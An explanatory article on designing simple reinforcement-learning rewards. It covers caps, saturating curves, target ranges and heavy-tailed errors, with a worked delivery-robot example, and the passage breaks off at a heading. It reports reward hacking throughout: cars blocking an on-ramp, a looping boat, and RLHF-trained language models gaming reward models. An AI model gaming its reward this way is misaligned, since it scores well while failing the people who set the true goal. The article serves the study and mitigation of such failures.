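# Caps, target ranges, normalization and deviation penalties in simple reward functions

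## Why optimizing a simple reward leads to extreme behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. It chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is now usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, usually with later rewards discounted a little. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

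Somebody has to write the reward function. The usual way is to pick a few measurable quantities, such as speed, energy use or distance to a goal, give each one a weight, and add them up:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature, and each w sets how much one unit of that feature is worth. This kind of reward is simple in that a person can read it term by term, and it is very common. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers how they had designed their rewards for self-driving cars. The teams behind eight publications answered, and all of them had started with a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or features by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems in which language models write and revise reward code, reports that most of the resulting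 functions are also weighted sums and that later revisions mainly tune the coefficients.

Training optimizes a proxy reward. The true reward is the function that would express what the designer wants, and as a rule nobody can write it down in full. Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Almost all pairs of reward functions are hackable. If the agent may use any policy, including partly random ones, the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return. So it is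 seldom worth asking whether a simple reward can be hacked in principle. It matters more how far training will raise the proxy return at the expense of the true return, and which policies it will find.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies for automated cars in a simulator where cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. The true goal included short commutes, but one version of the proxy rewarded high average velocity instead, which seems like nearly the same thing. Small networks learned to merge the automated cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and never had to slow down, so average velocity rose while the people in the stopped cars remained stuck. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and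 Dragan, 2024) reports that, in the same traffic simulator, a policy modelled on ordinary human driving earned a true reward of about −2,280, while a policy optimized for average speed earned about −57,380.

The proxy in this example was a reasonable choice. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually picture some distribution of behaviour and write a reward that captures the goal for that distribution. Among human drivers, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes, and drivers almost never park permanently on an on-ramp. The intended range of the reward is the set of feature values the designer had in mind. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in language models, where high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, but this correlation breaks down in unfamiliar situations.

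Optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training optimizes the proxy, pushes a policy out of the intended range. Pan and colleagues varied this pressure by changing network size, the number of training steps, action precision and observation quality. Optimization lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies they had built by hand.

### Marginal reward, and an invented robot

A monotone term always increases, or always decreases, as its feature grows. The marginal reward of a feature is the extra reward for a small further increase in it. If a term adds w per unit, the hundredth unit adds as much as the first, so training will keep raising the feature as long as one more unit lowers the rest of the reward by less than w. The feature stops rising when that loss reaches w per unit or when the feature hits a physical limit. The value the designer considers sensible has no effect,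 because the formula doesn't include it.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A delivery robot carries parcels in shifts of fixed length, and for every second of driving it earns

R(v) = 3v − 0.2v²

where v is its speed in metres per second. The first term pays for getting on with the deliveries, and the second stands for shocks to the parcel. In pilot runs v averaged 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a walking pace, and the designer was content with that. (How to turn such records into an intended range takes some care, but "around 1.2" will do for now.) The motor allows 6.

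The marginal reward is the derivative, R′(v) = 3 − 0.4v. It reaches zero at v = 7.5, so the reward is highest at that speed, but the motor cannot go that fast.

| Speed v (m/s) | Speed term | Shock term | R(v) per second | Marginal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.60 | −0.29 | 3.31 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 9.00 | −1.80 | 7.20 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 18.00 | −7.20 | 10.80 | 0.60 |
| 7.5 (out of reach) | 22.50 | −11.25 | 11.25 | 0 |

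So the robot drives at 6 m/s, 24 standard deviations above the pilot average, and receives more than three times the reward it did at walking pace. The marginal reward is still positive at that speed, so a better motor would make the robot drive even faster.

The mathematics gives no reason to expect training to settle on a mixture of fast and slow stretches. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted distribution of the states and actions it visits. The return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by their shares in that distribution, so it is linear in how the policy divides its time, whatever curve R(v) follows. A robot that spent half its shift at 1.2 m/s and half at 6 would average 7.06 per second, and every minute moved from the slow speed to the fast one would raise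 that average. In a finite environment, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. A linear function on such a solid always has a maximum at a corner, so optimization pushes the policy to the boundary of what the environment permits. The boundary is not always bad. In the small simulated worlds sampled for the paper, the true reward first rose and then fell under growing optimization pressure in only 19.3% of the experiments.

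Outcomes are worse for the features that the formula leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that a person cares about and a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. They prove that if the proxy always increases with the attributes it includes, and the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to increase an included attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the optimization could not have converged.

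This need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves point out. Whether it becomes one depends on what they term sensitivity, the utility that an attribute yields per unit of the constraint it uses up:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is the person's utility, C the constraint and sᵢ the amount of attribute i. At the person's own optimum all the sensitivities are equal, which is the familiar rule of spending until the last dollar does as much good in one place as in another. If sensitivity falls as an attribute grows, the early trades in favour of the proxy can be good ones and the later ones terrible. Under their conditions, which include a low enough floor for the neglected attributes, true utility can fall without limit. The robot's formula leaves out battery wear, noise and the nerves of anyone sharing the pavement. At 1.2 m/s none of these was worth a term.

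A reward term can also contribute more to the return if the policy collects it for longer, since rewards add up over time. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards the final one. The policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate state indefinitely. Skalse and colleagues mention a well-known similar case, in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items and ignored the track.

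Recent reward-design systems still produce extreme behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Of 67 learned policies for simulated humanoids, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the paper's authors, so this is a small study. But two policies written by hand, which hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, earned comparable scores, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the training.

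### Why tuned weights do not carry over

The robot's designer could correct the shock weight by raising it from 0.2 to 1.25, which puts the optimum at exactly 1.2 m/s. Tuning by trial and error amounts to making corrections like this, and it may be good enough for one robot in one building. But the designer can learn little about what the weight should be from behaviour inside the intended range.

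At 1.2 m/s the shock term subtracts only 0.29 from a speed term of 3.6, so almost any weight or curve would have looked fine in the pilot runs. Suppose the real damage to parcels grows with the fourth power of speed and happens to equal the shock term, 0.2v², at 1.2 m/s. Between 1.0 and 1.4 m/s the two curves never differ by more than 0.15, on a reward of about 3, so the pilot data could not have shown which one was right. At 6 m/s, however, the squared penalty is 7.2 and the fourth-power penalty is 180.

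*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested hand-written rewards for simulated arm movements. When the reward had no effort term, varying the weight on the distance term by three orders of magnitude hardly changed the results. The paper presents this as an advantage because designers don't need to find one exact set of weights, which seems fair for the tasks it tested. But if weights a thousandfold apart produce the same good behaviour, that behaviour is very weak evidence for any one of them. When the reward included an effort term, the balance between the terms did matter, and too large an effort weight made the simulated arm fail its task.

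*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training environment has no lava, so the reward's weight on lava, in effect zero, never influences the robot's behaviour there. When the robot later meets lava, it drives straight through. More generally, the paper argues that a designed reward is only an observation about which behaviour is good in the training environment, and that any other reward that would have produced similar behaviour there deserves equal credence.

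In self-driving research, a serious trade-off went untested. Knox and colleagues compared the return for a drive that goes well until it ends in a crash halfway with the return for leaving the car parked. Of nine published rewards that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash higher. They also calculated how many kilometres per collision each reward required before driving scored higher than staying parked. Even the strictest reward allowed a crash rate 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair. Tuning by hand had presumably given all these teams cars that drove to their satisfaction. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which would put the final weights under more optimization pressure than they faced during tuning.

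A wrong weight does not always do harm. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards. Four had the right features in the wrong proportions, and only one of these lowered the true reward. The other five used the wrong features or measured them over too narrow a domain, and four of these lowered it. The sample is small, but it would make sense if a wrong weight mattered only where the optimizer can reach states in which the misweighted term is large. A designer rarely knows in advance which states those are. Even the corrected robot is fragile in this way. With the shock weight at 1.25, a smoother floor that halves the shocks moves the optimum from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s, six standard deviations out.

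### Four remedies and two questions

Designers can constrain a simple reward in four main ways while keeping it simple. A cap stops the reward from increasing once a feature passes a fixed value, and a saturating transform smoothly flattens the reward towards a ceiling. A target range gives full reward inside an interval and less on both sides of it. Rescaling puts the terms on a common scale before combining them, so that no term dominates merely because of its units. A deviation penalty reduces the reward when the policy departs from the states or behaviour of a stated baseline.

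Caps, target ranges, normalization and deviation penalties each raise two questions. Does the optimum stay in the intended range, which for the robot means near 1.2 m/s? And if going faster no longer increases the reward, what does the optimizer do instead?

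## Recording the range the designer had in mind

A cap needs a value at which the reward stops growing, a target range needs a lower and an upper limit, rescaling needs a measure of how much each feature normally varies, and a deviation penalty needs a baseline. The weighted sum contains none of these numbers. The obvious place to get them is a record of behaviour that people were already content with.

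### From logs to a range

The designer first collects examples of acceptable behaviour, such as logs of people doing the task, runs of an older controller, or the robot's pilot runs. The designer removes any run that somebody objected to, because the range would otherwise include that behaviour. The designer then records the mean, the standard deviation, and a low and a high percentile (say the 5th and 95th) for every feature in the reward and for a few that the reward omits.

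The percentiles matter because many features have skewed distributions. The gap between the robot and the nearest person might average three metres but shrink to 40 centimetres in one reading out of twenty, and the mean alone would not show this. Speed is less skewed. Suppose 90% of the pilot readings lie between 0.9 and 1.5 m/s, spread evenly around the average. The designer takes this as the robot's intended range.

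The record should also show which features rise and fall together. If two features always do, the logs can't show which of them the designer cares about. For the delivery robot, speed and parcels per hour are probably such a pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a case in which two sensors both identified the terrain correctly during training, but in the test world lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took its written reward literally could drive onto the lava if that reward relied on the first sensor.

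### Four kinds of term

Percentiles show only the values a feature has taken, so the designer also goes through the reward term by term, imagines each feature at its physical limit, and asks at what value people would stop wanting more. The designer then uses the answers to sort the terms into four kinds.

| Kind of term | Delivery robot | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Good up to a point | Speed, if slowness matters only because parcels arrive late | Cap or saturate it |
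| Best at a value | Gap to the person ahead: too small frightens, too large blocks the robot | Pay for a target range |
| Pure cost | Shocks to the parcel | Leave it uncapped and put it on a common scale with the rest |
| Event that can be repeated | Marking a parcel as delivered | Pay once per parcel, or only for net progress |

Speed could also belong in the second row. If a slow robot is itself a nuisance on the pavement, then slow driving needs its own penalty, which a cap doesn't provide.

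Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list several published driving rewards that make good practice material. In one, Min, Kim and Huh (2019) gave a car (v − 40)/40 for speeds v between 40 and 80 km/h, subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.25 for a lane change, and added 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle. More speed is good up to a point, and the allowed range already stops it at 80. Fewer collisions are always better. Overtaking can be repeated, and nothing in the formula as the slides give it prevents a car from dropping back and passing the same lorry again for another 0.5.

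Knox shows the same fault in a small grid world where the agent should reach a goal quickly. If each step towards the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0, an agent can step back and forth and collect a point every two moves indefinitely, whereas reaching the goal ends its rewards. A reward of −1 per step until the goal avoids this, because the return is then minus the number of steps taken.

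Some training code clips every reward to a fixed interval, which can cap a penalty that the designer meant to leave uncapped. Knox warns about this with the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the code clips both to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes the same size as the arrival reward.

### Rates and totals

The robot's reward is a rate, paid per second, but training maximizes a total. What the total favours depends on when the episode ends. In a shift of fixed length the robot earns most at 6 m/s. Now suppose instead that the episode ends at the customer's door, 600 metres away, and ignore discounting. Dividing R(v) = 3v − 0.2v² by the speed gives the reward per metre:

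R(v)/v = 3 − 0.2v

The trip's total reward falls as speed rises, from 1,788 at 0.1 m/s to 1,656 at 1.2 m/s and 1,080 at 6 m/s. The same formula that made the robot race now favors very slow travel, even though the delivery takes an hour and forty minutes at 0.1 m/s. The record should therefore state whether each feature's unit is per second, per metre or per episode, and what ends an episode.

Behaviors with the same total reward can also differ in ways that people care about. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a self-driving car for the fraction of the route it completes, which adds up to 1 over a successful trip. A car that always stops halfway then gets the same average total as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. The authors would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

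Ratios can also mislead when read alone. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the car's autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Since disengagements often prevent collisions, a cautious safety driver can lower the miles per disengagement while raising the miles per collision. Knox and colleagues suggest reading the two figures together.

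### When a proxy tracks the goal only inside the range

Laidlaw and colleagues give a precise meaning to the idea that a reward captures the goal for ordinary behaviour. They start from a base policy, which is known behaviour such as typical human driving, and look at the states and actions it visits. For each of these, let R̃ be the proxy reward and R the true reward. Subtract from each its average under the base policy, divide by its standard deviation there, and average the product:

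r = E_base[ ((R̃ − mean of R̃) / σ_R̃) × ((R − mean of R) / σ_R) ]

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. If r is above zero, R̃ is an r-correlated proxy. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. (The paper also proves a bound on the true reward of policies that stay near the base policy, which is the basis for one kind of deviation penalty.)

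In the traffic simulator, the proxy reward has a term for average velocity where the true reward has one for commute time. The other terms, for acceleration and the distance between cars, are the same in both rewards and have the same weights, according to Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. For the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to imitate recordings of a standard model of human driving. The two rewards were clearly correlated in the states this policy visited, but hardly any of those states resembled the blocked on-ramp.

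Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in states the base policy never visits. A designer also can't calculate r exactly, because that would require the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose trained policy did best in the worst case. For traffic this was 0.3, which is a tuned setting rather than a measurement of how well speed tracks commute time. A designer can get a rough estimate of r by having people score a sample of pilot runs and correlating their scores with the proxy.

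The robot provides a small worked case. If the real damage to parcels again follows the fourth-power curve, and parcels and speed are all that matters, the true reward is

T(v) = 3v − 0.139v⁴

The speeds 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 m/s can stand in for the pilot logs. Their mean is 1.2 m/s and their standard deviation is 0.2 m/s, as in the record.

| Speed (m/s) | Proxy R(v) | True reward T(v) |
|---|---|---|
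| 0.9 | 2.54 | 2.61 |
| 1.1 | 3.06 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| 1.3 | 3.56 | 3.50 |
| 1.5 | 4.05 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 5.20 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 7.20 | −2.25 |
| 4 | 8.80 | −23.6 |
| 5 | 10.00 | −71.8 |
| 6 | 10.80 | −162 |

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.99 over the five pilot speeds but −0.85 over speeds from 2 to 6 m/s. The true reward peaks near 1.75 m/s, just above the fastest pilot speed, and beyond that peak it falls as the proxy rises. A high correlation is therefore evidence that the proxy works only within the range of speeds tested.

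### Checks to run by hand

Some faults outside the range show up with pencil and paper, before any training. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. Four of them identify definite faults:

- the reward pays for a way of behaving instead of an outcome, without any guarantee that this is safe;
- it ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from people;
- it accepts more risk than people would;
- it pays for a loophole that training can find.

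The other four are warnings. The first is that the reward may omit an outcome that matters. The second is that two terms may count the same outcome, as when a car is penalized for a collision and again for the repair. The third is tuning by trial and error, which is very common. Knox and his collaborators surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward that way. The fourth is an incomplete description of the problem, such as one that doesn't state when an episode ends.

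Comparing the rewards for two outcomes takes only two multiplications here, and it reveals a fault. The robot's formula has no term for collisions. A robot that drives at a steady 1.2 m/s for a one-hour shift earns about 11,900, while one that drives at 6 m/s for twenty minutes and then ends its shift by running somebody over earns 12,960. Everyone would prefer the first shift, but the formula gives the second a higher reward.

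A reward can rank the outcomes correctly and still accept far too much risk. In Knox's example, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. But a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward prefers it to the parked car. If p is the chance of success, driving and parking break even when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6, or one crash in six trips. To move the break-even point to one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be almost 100,000. Penalties that large make it hard to put terms on a common scale.

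To test for a suspected loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run that contains the odd behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two runs' returns. If the worse run has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. Rewards for behaving in a particular way are harder to judge, and 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed clearly contained such rewards. One penalized changing lanes, even though a car may need to do so to move away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

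*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that autonomous driving is too complex for anyone to verify by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour. It proposes software that generates critical scenarios as a first step towards automatic checking. The objection seems right for loopholes, because a designer has to think of them before testing them. It applies less to the crash comparison, which requires only two outcomes and the formula.

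### What the record can't show

The record is useful even after the reward is finished. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, calculates how strongly the written weights w̃ support any candidate for the true weights w*. It assumes that a designer tends to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × E[w*·φ])

The expectation is the true reward that a robot following w̃ would earn in the training environment, and β represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. One of their approximations requires little information about the designer's choice beyond the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The designer has just tabulated something close to these averages.

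The robot then plans for the worst of the plausible weights. This requires a reference point, because otherwise adding a constant to a feature can change which plan looks safest. In a preliminary comparison, the average feature values from training worked best. The resulting robots mostly avoided the lava, including in versions where the designer had no feature for it. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, such a robot also avoids good things it hasn't seen before, such as a giant pot of gold.

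Any range taken from pilot data has the same weakness, because the pilot runs may cover a narrow range of behaviour or not be very good. In the traffic simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy trained directly on the true reward earned about −930, compared with −2,280 for the policy modelled on human driving. Ordinary driving was acceptable but far from the best available, so strict limits drawn from it could rule out some of the improvement. The delivery robot would lose less, although its best speed of 1.75 m/s lies outside the recorded range. Compared with that speed, it earns 16% less true reward at 1.2 m/s and only 4% less at 1.5 m/s.

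More varied pilot runs help, if somebody can do them safely. It also helps to record where each edge of the range came from. A speed limit on the pavement is a reason to stop at a particular value, but 1.5 m/s is only the 95th percentile of the robot's observed speeds. A few supervised runs at 1.8 m/s could justify raising it.

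## Capping and saturating a term

The pilot record puts the upper edge of the robot's intended range at 1.5 m/s, the 95th percentile of its speeds. The simplest remedy is to stop paying for speed at that point:

R(v) = 3·min(v, 1.5) − 0.2v²

Just below the cap, the marginal reward is 3 − 0.4v, or 2.4, so the robot gains by speeding up. Just above it, the speed term is constant and the shock term makes the marginal reward −0.6. The reward is therefore highest at exactly 1.5 m/s, where it is 4.05 per second.

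The cap needs the shock term to do this, because a cap only removes the incentive to go faster. An incentive to slow down has to come from a penalty. If the designer deletes the shock term, every speed from 1.5 to 6 m/s earns 4.5 per second, so the reward doesn't favor any speed in that range. The trained robot might drive at 1.5 m/s or at 5 m/s, depending on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights.

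### Curves that flatten

A saturating transform replaces the corner with a gradual bend. In the formulas below, x is the feature, c sets how soon the curve bends, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

| Transform | Slope | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| min(x, c) | 1 below c, 0 above | c |
| 1 − exp(−x/c) | exp(−x/c)/c | 1 |
| tanh(x/c) | (1 − tanh²(x/c))/c | 1 |
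| σ((x − m)/c) | σ(1 − σ)/c | 1 |
| ln(1 + x/c) | 1/(c + x) | none |
| √x | 1/(2√x) | none |

The exponential curve reaches 63% of its ceiling at x = c and 95% at 3c. Tanh stays straighter at first, reaching 76% at c, and then flattens faster, reaching 99.5% at 3c. The sigmoid is steepest at its midpoint m and nearly flat far from it on either side, so a policy that starts far below m gains almost no reward from a small improvement.

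The logarithm and the square root slow the growth of a term without stopping it. Each doubling of a large x adds about 0.69 to the logarithm, and a fourfold increase doubles the square root. A signed version of the logarithm, symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1), is popular for compressing very large numbers. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* that the highest possible scores in a set of Atari video games range from 10 points to 89 million. Symlog turns these into about 2.4 and 18.3. A neural network can handle that range much more easily, but a policy that could score 890 million would still get a larger reward.

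The table shows the difference for the robot. The smooth curves have a multiplier of 4.5 and bend at c = 1.5, so they start with a slope of 3, like the original term. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so it is scaled to equal 4.5 at 1.5 m/s instead. The third column uses the earlier true reward, in which damage to parcels grows with the fourth power of speed.

| Speed term | Best speed (m/s) | True reward there | Best speed if a smoother floor halves the shocks |
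|---|---|---|---|
| 3v (no cap) | 6 | −162 | 6 |
| 3·min(v, 1.5) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 4.5(1 − exp(−v/1.5)) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 4.5·tanh(v/1.5) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 4.5·ln(1 + v/1.5) | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 4.5·√(v/1.5) | 2.8 | 0.2 | 4.4 |

The three bounded curves do equally well on the ordinary floor but differ when the floor changes. The hard cap holds the robot at 1.5 m/s for any shock weight above 0 and up to 1, because the marginal reward falls abruptly by 3 at the cap, and any marginal penalty within that gap gives the same optimal speed. A smooth curve has no such gap, so its optimal speed shifts whenever the penalty changes. This stability is an advantage of the hard cap, and I expect designers who choose tanh because it looks tidier to give it up without noticing.

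### Placing the ceiling and the bend

The ceiling sets the largest penalty the term can offset. With a ceiling of 4.5, no speed can offset a penalty above 4.5 per second, whereas the original term could reach 18. The bend determines the speed at which the robot settles, and the percentile from the pilot record is only a starting point for choosing it.

With the exponential curve, the robot settles at the speed where the slope of the speed term equals the slope of the shock term, 3·exp(−v/c) = 0.4v. To make that speed 1.5 m/s, the designer sets v to 1.5 and solves for c, which gives 0.93 and lowers the ceiling to 2.8. On the smoother floor, the optimum then moves to 1.9 m/s instead of 2.6 m/s. But this calculation requires knowing the cost curve at 1.5 m/s, and the pilot runs gave little information about it.

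A hard cap also needs adjusting if the robot cannot hold its speed exactly. Suppose the speed varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, as in the pilot runs. Dipping below the cap loses more reward than overshooting it, so the robot does best with an average of 1.65 m/s, which is above the intended 1.5 m/s. To bring the average down to 1.5 m/s, the designer would have to set the cap at about 1.33 m/s.

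### Squashing the whole reward

Designers and training software often squash the finished sum instead of one term. If the designer passes the original 3v − 0.2v² through a sigmoid, the speed with the highest reward stays the same, because a sigmoid always rises. The same is true of any strictly increasing transform in a problem with one step and no noise. Unlike capping the speed term, squashing the sum doesn't change how much shock is acceptable for a given gain in speed.

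Saturating a term can still affect behaviour when outcomes are random. Suppose one route earns 4 for certain and another earns 12 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average, 6 to 4. Applying a sigmoid to each outcome makes the certain route worth 0.98 and the gamble 0.75 on average, so the certain route now ranks higher.

Saturation also affects learning. If the designer subtracts the reward at walking pace and uses σ(R(v) − R(1.2)), the marginal reward is 0.63 at 1.2 m/s but only about 0.0003 at 6 m/s. Training that started at walking pace would improve quickly at first, then very slowly, and might well end before the speed reached the motor's limit.

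Other penalties can also easily outweigh a flat reward. If the designer subtracts 0.01v outside the sigmoid, the optimum falls from 6 to 3.7 m/s. Subtracting the same penalty from the raw reward would leave the optimum at 6 m/s, because the marginal reward there is still 0.6.

### A sigmoid reward for language models

The most detailed comparison of squashed rewards comes from research on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model to raise the reward model's score. Too much of this training produces long or incoherent answers that still score highly.

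Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two principles for such rewards: they should have a bound, and they should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their own version is

r_RL = σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r_ref is its score for an answer that the model wrote before reinforcement learning began. At the start the two scores are about equal, which is exactly where the sigmoid is steepest. The result also has a meaning. Under the usual model of pairwise choice, it is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the old one.

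They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the return. To test the first principle, they replaced the score r with min(r, 5.0) and trained for two passes through the data. This cap greatly reduced reward hacking, as did a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model.

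For the second principle, they built a bounded curve that rises late, σ(3(r − r_ref − 3)). Its slope at the starting point is almost 700 times smaller than the ordinary sigmoid's. Win rates were low early on, as expected, but reward hacking surprisingly appeared later in training, after the curve had risen steeply and flattened. So a ceiling alone was not enough to prevent reward hacking, and how the curve approached the ceiling also mattered.

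They then compared several ways of transforming the score, using the model after one pass through the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged its answers against the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference score | 70.81% |
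| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.56% |
| Unshaped score | 0.10% |
| Score standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.00% |

The clipping window is centred on a running mean, so its ceiling rises when the policy finds answers with higher scores. This would explain why clipping did not share the fixed ceiling's success. Standardization sets no ceiling. The running minimum and maximum also move, and the win rate under that method fell when training continued for a second pass, while the win rate under the sigmoid stayed fairly steady.

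A careful practitioner would see a smaller gain than the one in the table, because the 0.10% win rate comes from a model whose training continued long after it had gone wrong. As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint, the saved version with the highest win rate. It mainly provides a longer period in which it is safe to stop training, and a reward curve that levels off at about the right time. Both are useful because nobody knows in advance when to stop.

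The benefit also depended on the model and the algorithm. In a second set of experiments, with different data and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the larger Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero under PPO with the unshaped reward, while the sigmoid kept training stable. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse under either reward. Under GRPO, which has no critic and scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, Qwen3-4B-Base ended slightly better without the sigmoid, at 84% against 81%. Llama3.1-8B did show reward hacking under GRPO, which the sigmoid reduced but didn't prevent. Its win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and ended near 62% with the sigmoid.

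Fu and colleagues think the critic explains much of this. Very large rewards make the return hard to predict, and a bad critic makes policy updates unstable. GRPO has no critic. It also divides the differences in reward between answers to a prompt by their standard deviation, which restores much of the spread that the sigmoid removed, and this may be a second reason.

The diagnosis probably carries over to a hand-written reward. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid's output tracked the judged win rate until it reached roughly 0.8, after which higher values meant little. The curve was already flattening where the proxy stopped being informative, and a designer with a record of scored pilot runs can look for the same point. The remedy carries over less well. A reward model's high scores are often plain errors, so weakening the incentive to chase them may be enough. The robot's high score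 at 6 m/s is not a scoring error, because the formula really does rank that speed highest, with or without a sigmoid.

### Errors with heavy tails

A fixed bound completely removes one kind of failure. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. RLHF normally penalizes divergence from a reference model to try to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. They prove that this penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence, but are no more useful than the reference model.

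Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy copies the reference model 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise picks an outcome with an error above 10,000. This raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.02 nats because the policy behaves normally almost all the time. A second policy that picks errors above a million once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10, and its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the reward for each outcome is capped at 5, the first policy gains only about 0.005 from its rare outcomes and the second about 0.00005, so extreme values are no longer worth seeking.

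The bound has to apply to each outcome, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues point out that if the designer squashes the expected reward instead, the best policies are again useless, because once the average is near its ceiling, a policy does best by staying close to the reference model and getting its reward from rare extremes. For the robot, this means capping every speed reading. If the designer caps only the hourly average at 1.5 m/s, a single false reading of 5,400 m/s gives a parked robot the full speed reward for the hour.

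It isn't clear that heavy tails are a common cause of trouble in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on up to 30,000 random texts and on text written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, a very small gain for a divergence of 13.35. These results don't cover hand-written features, which may depend on a sensor or simulator that occasionally returns absurd values.

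Bounding a reward also does harm when extreme outcomes actually occur. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### What Atari agents could no longer tell apart

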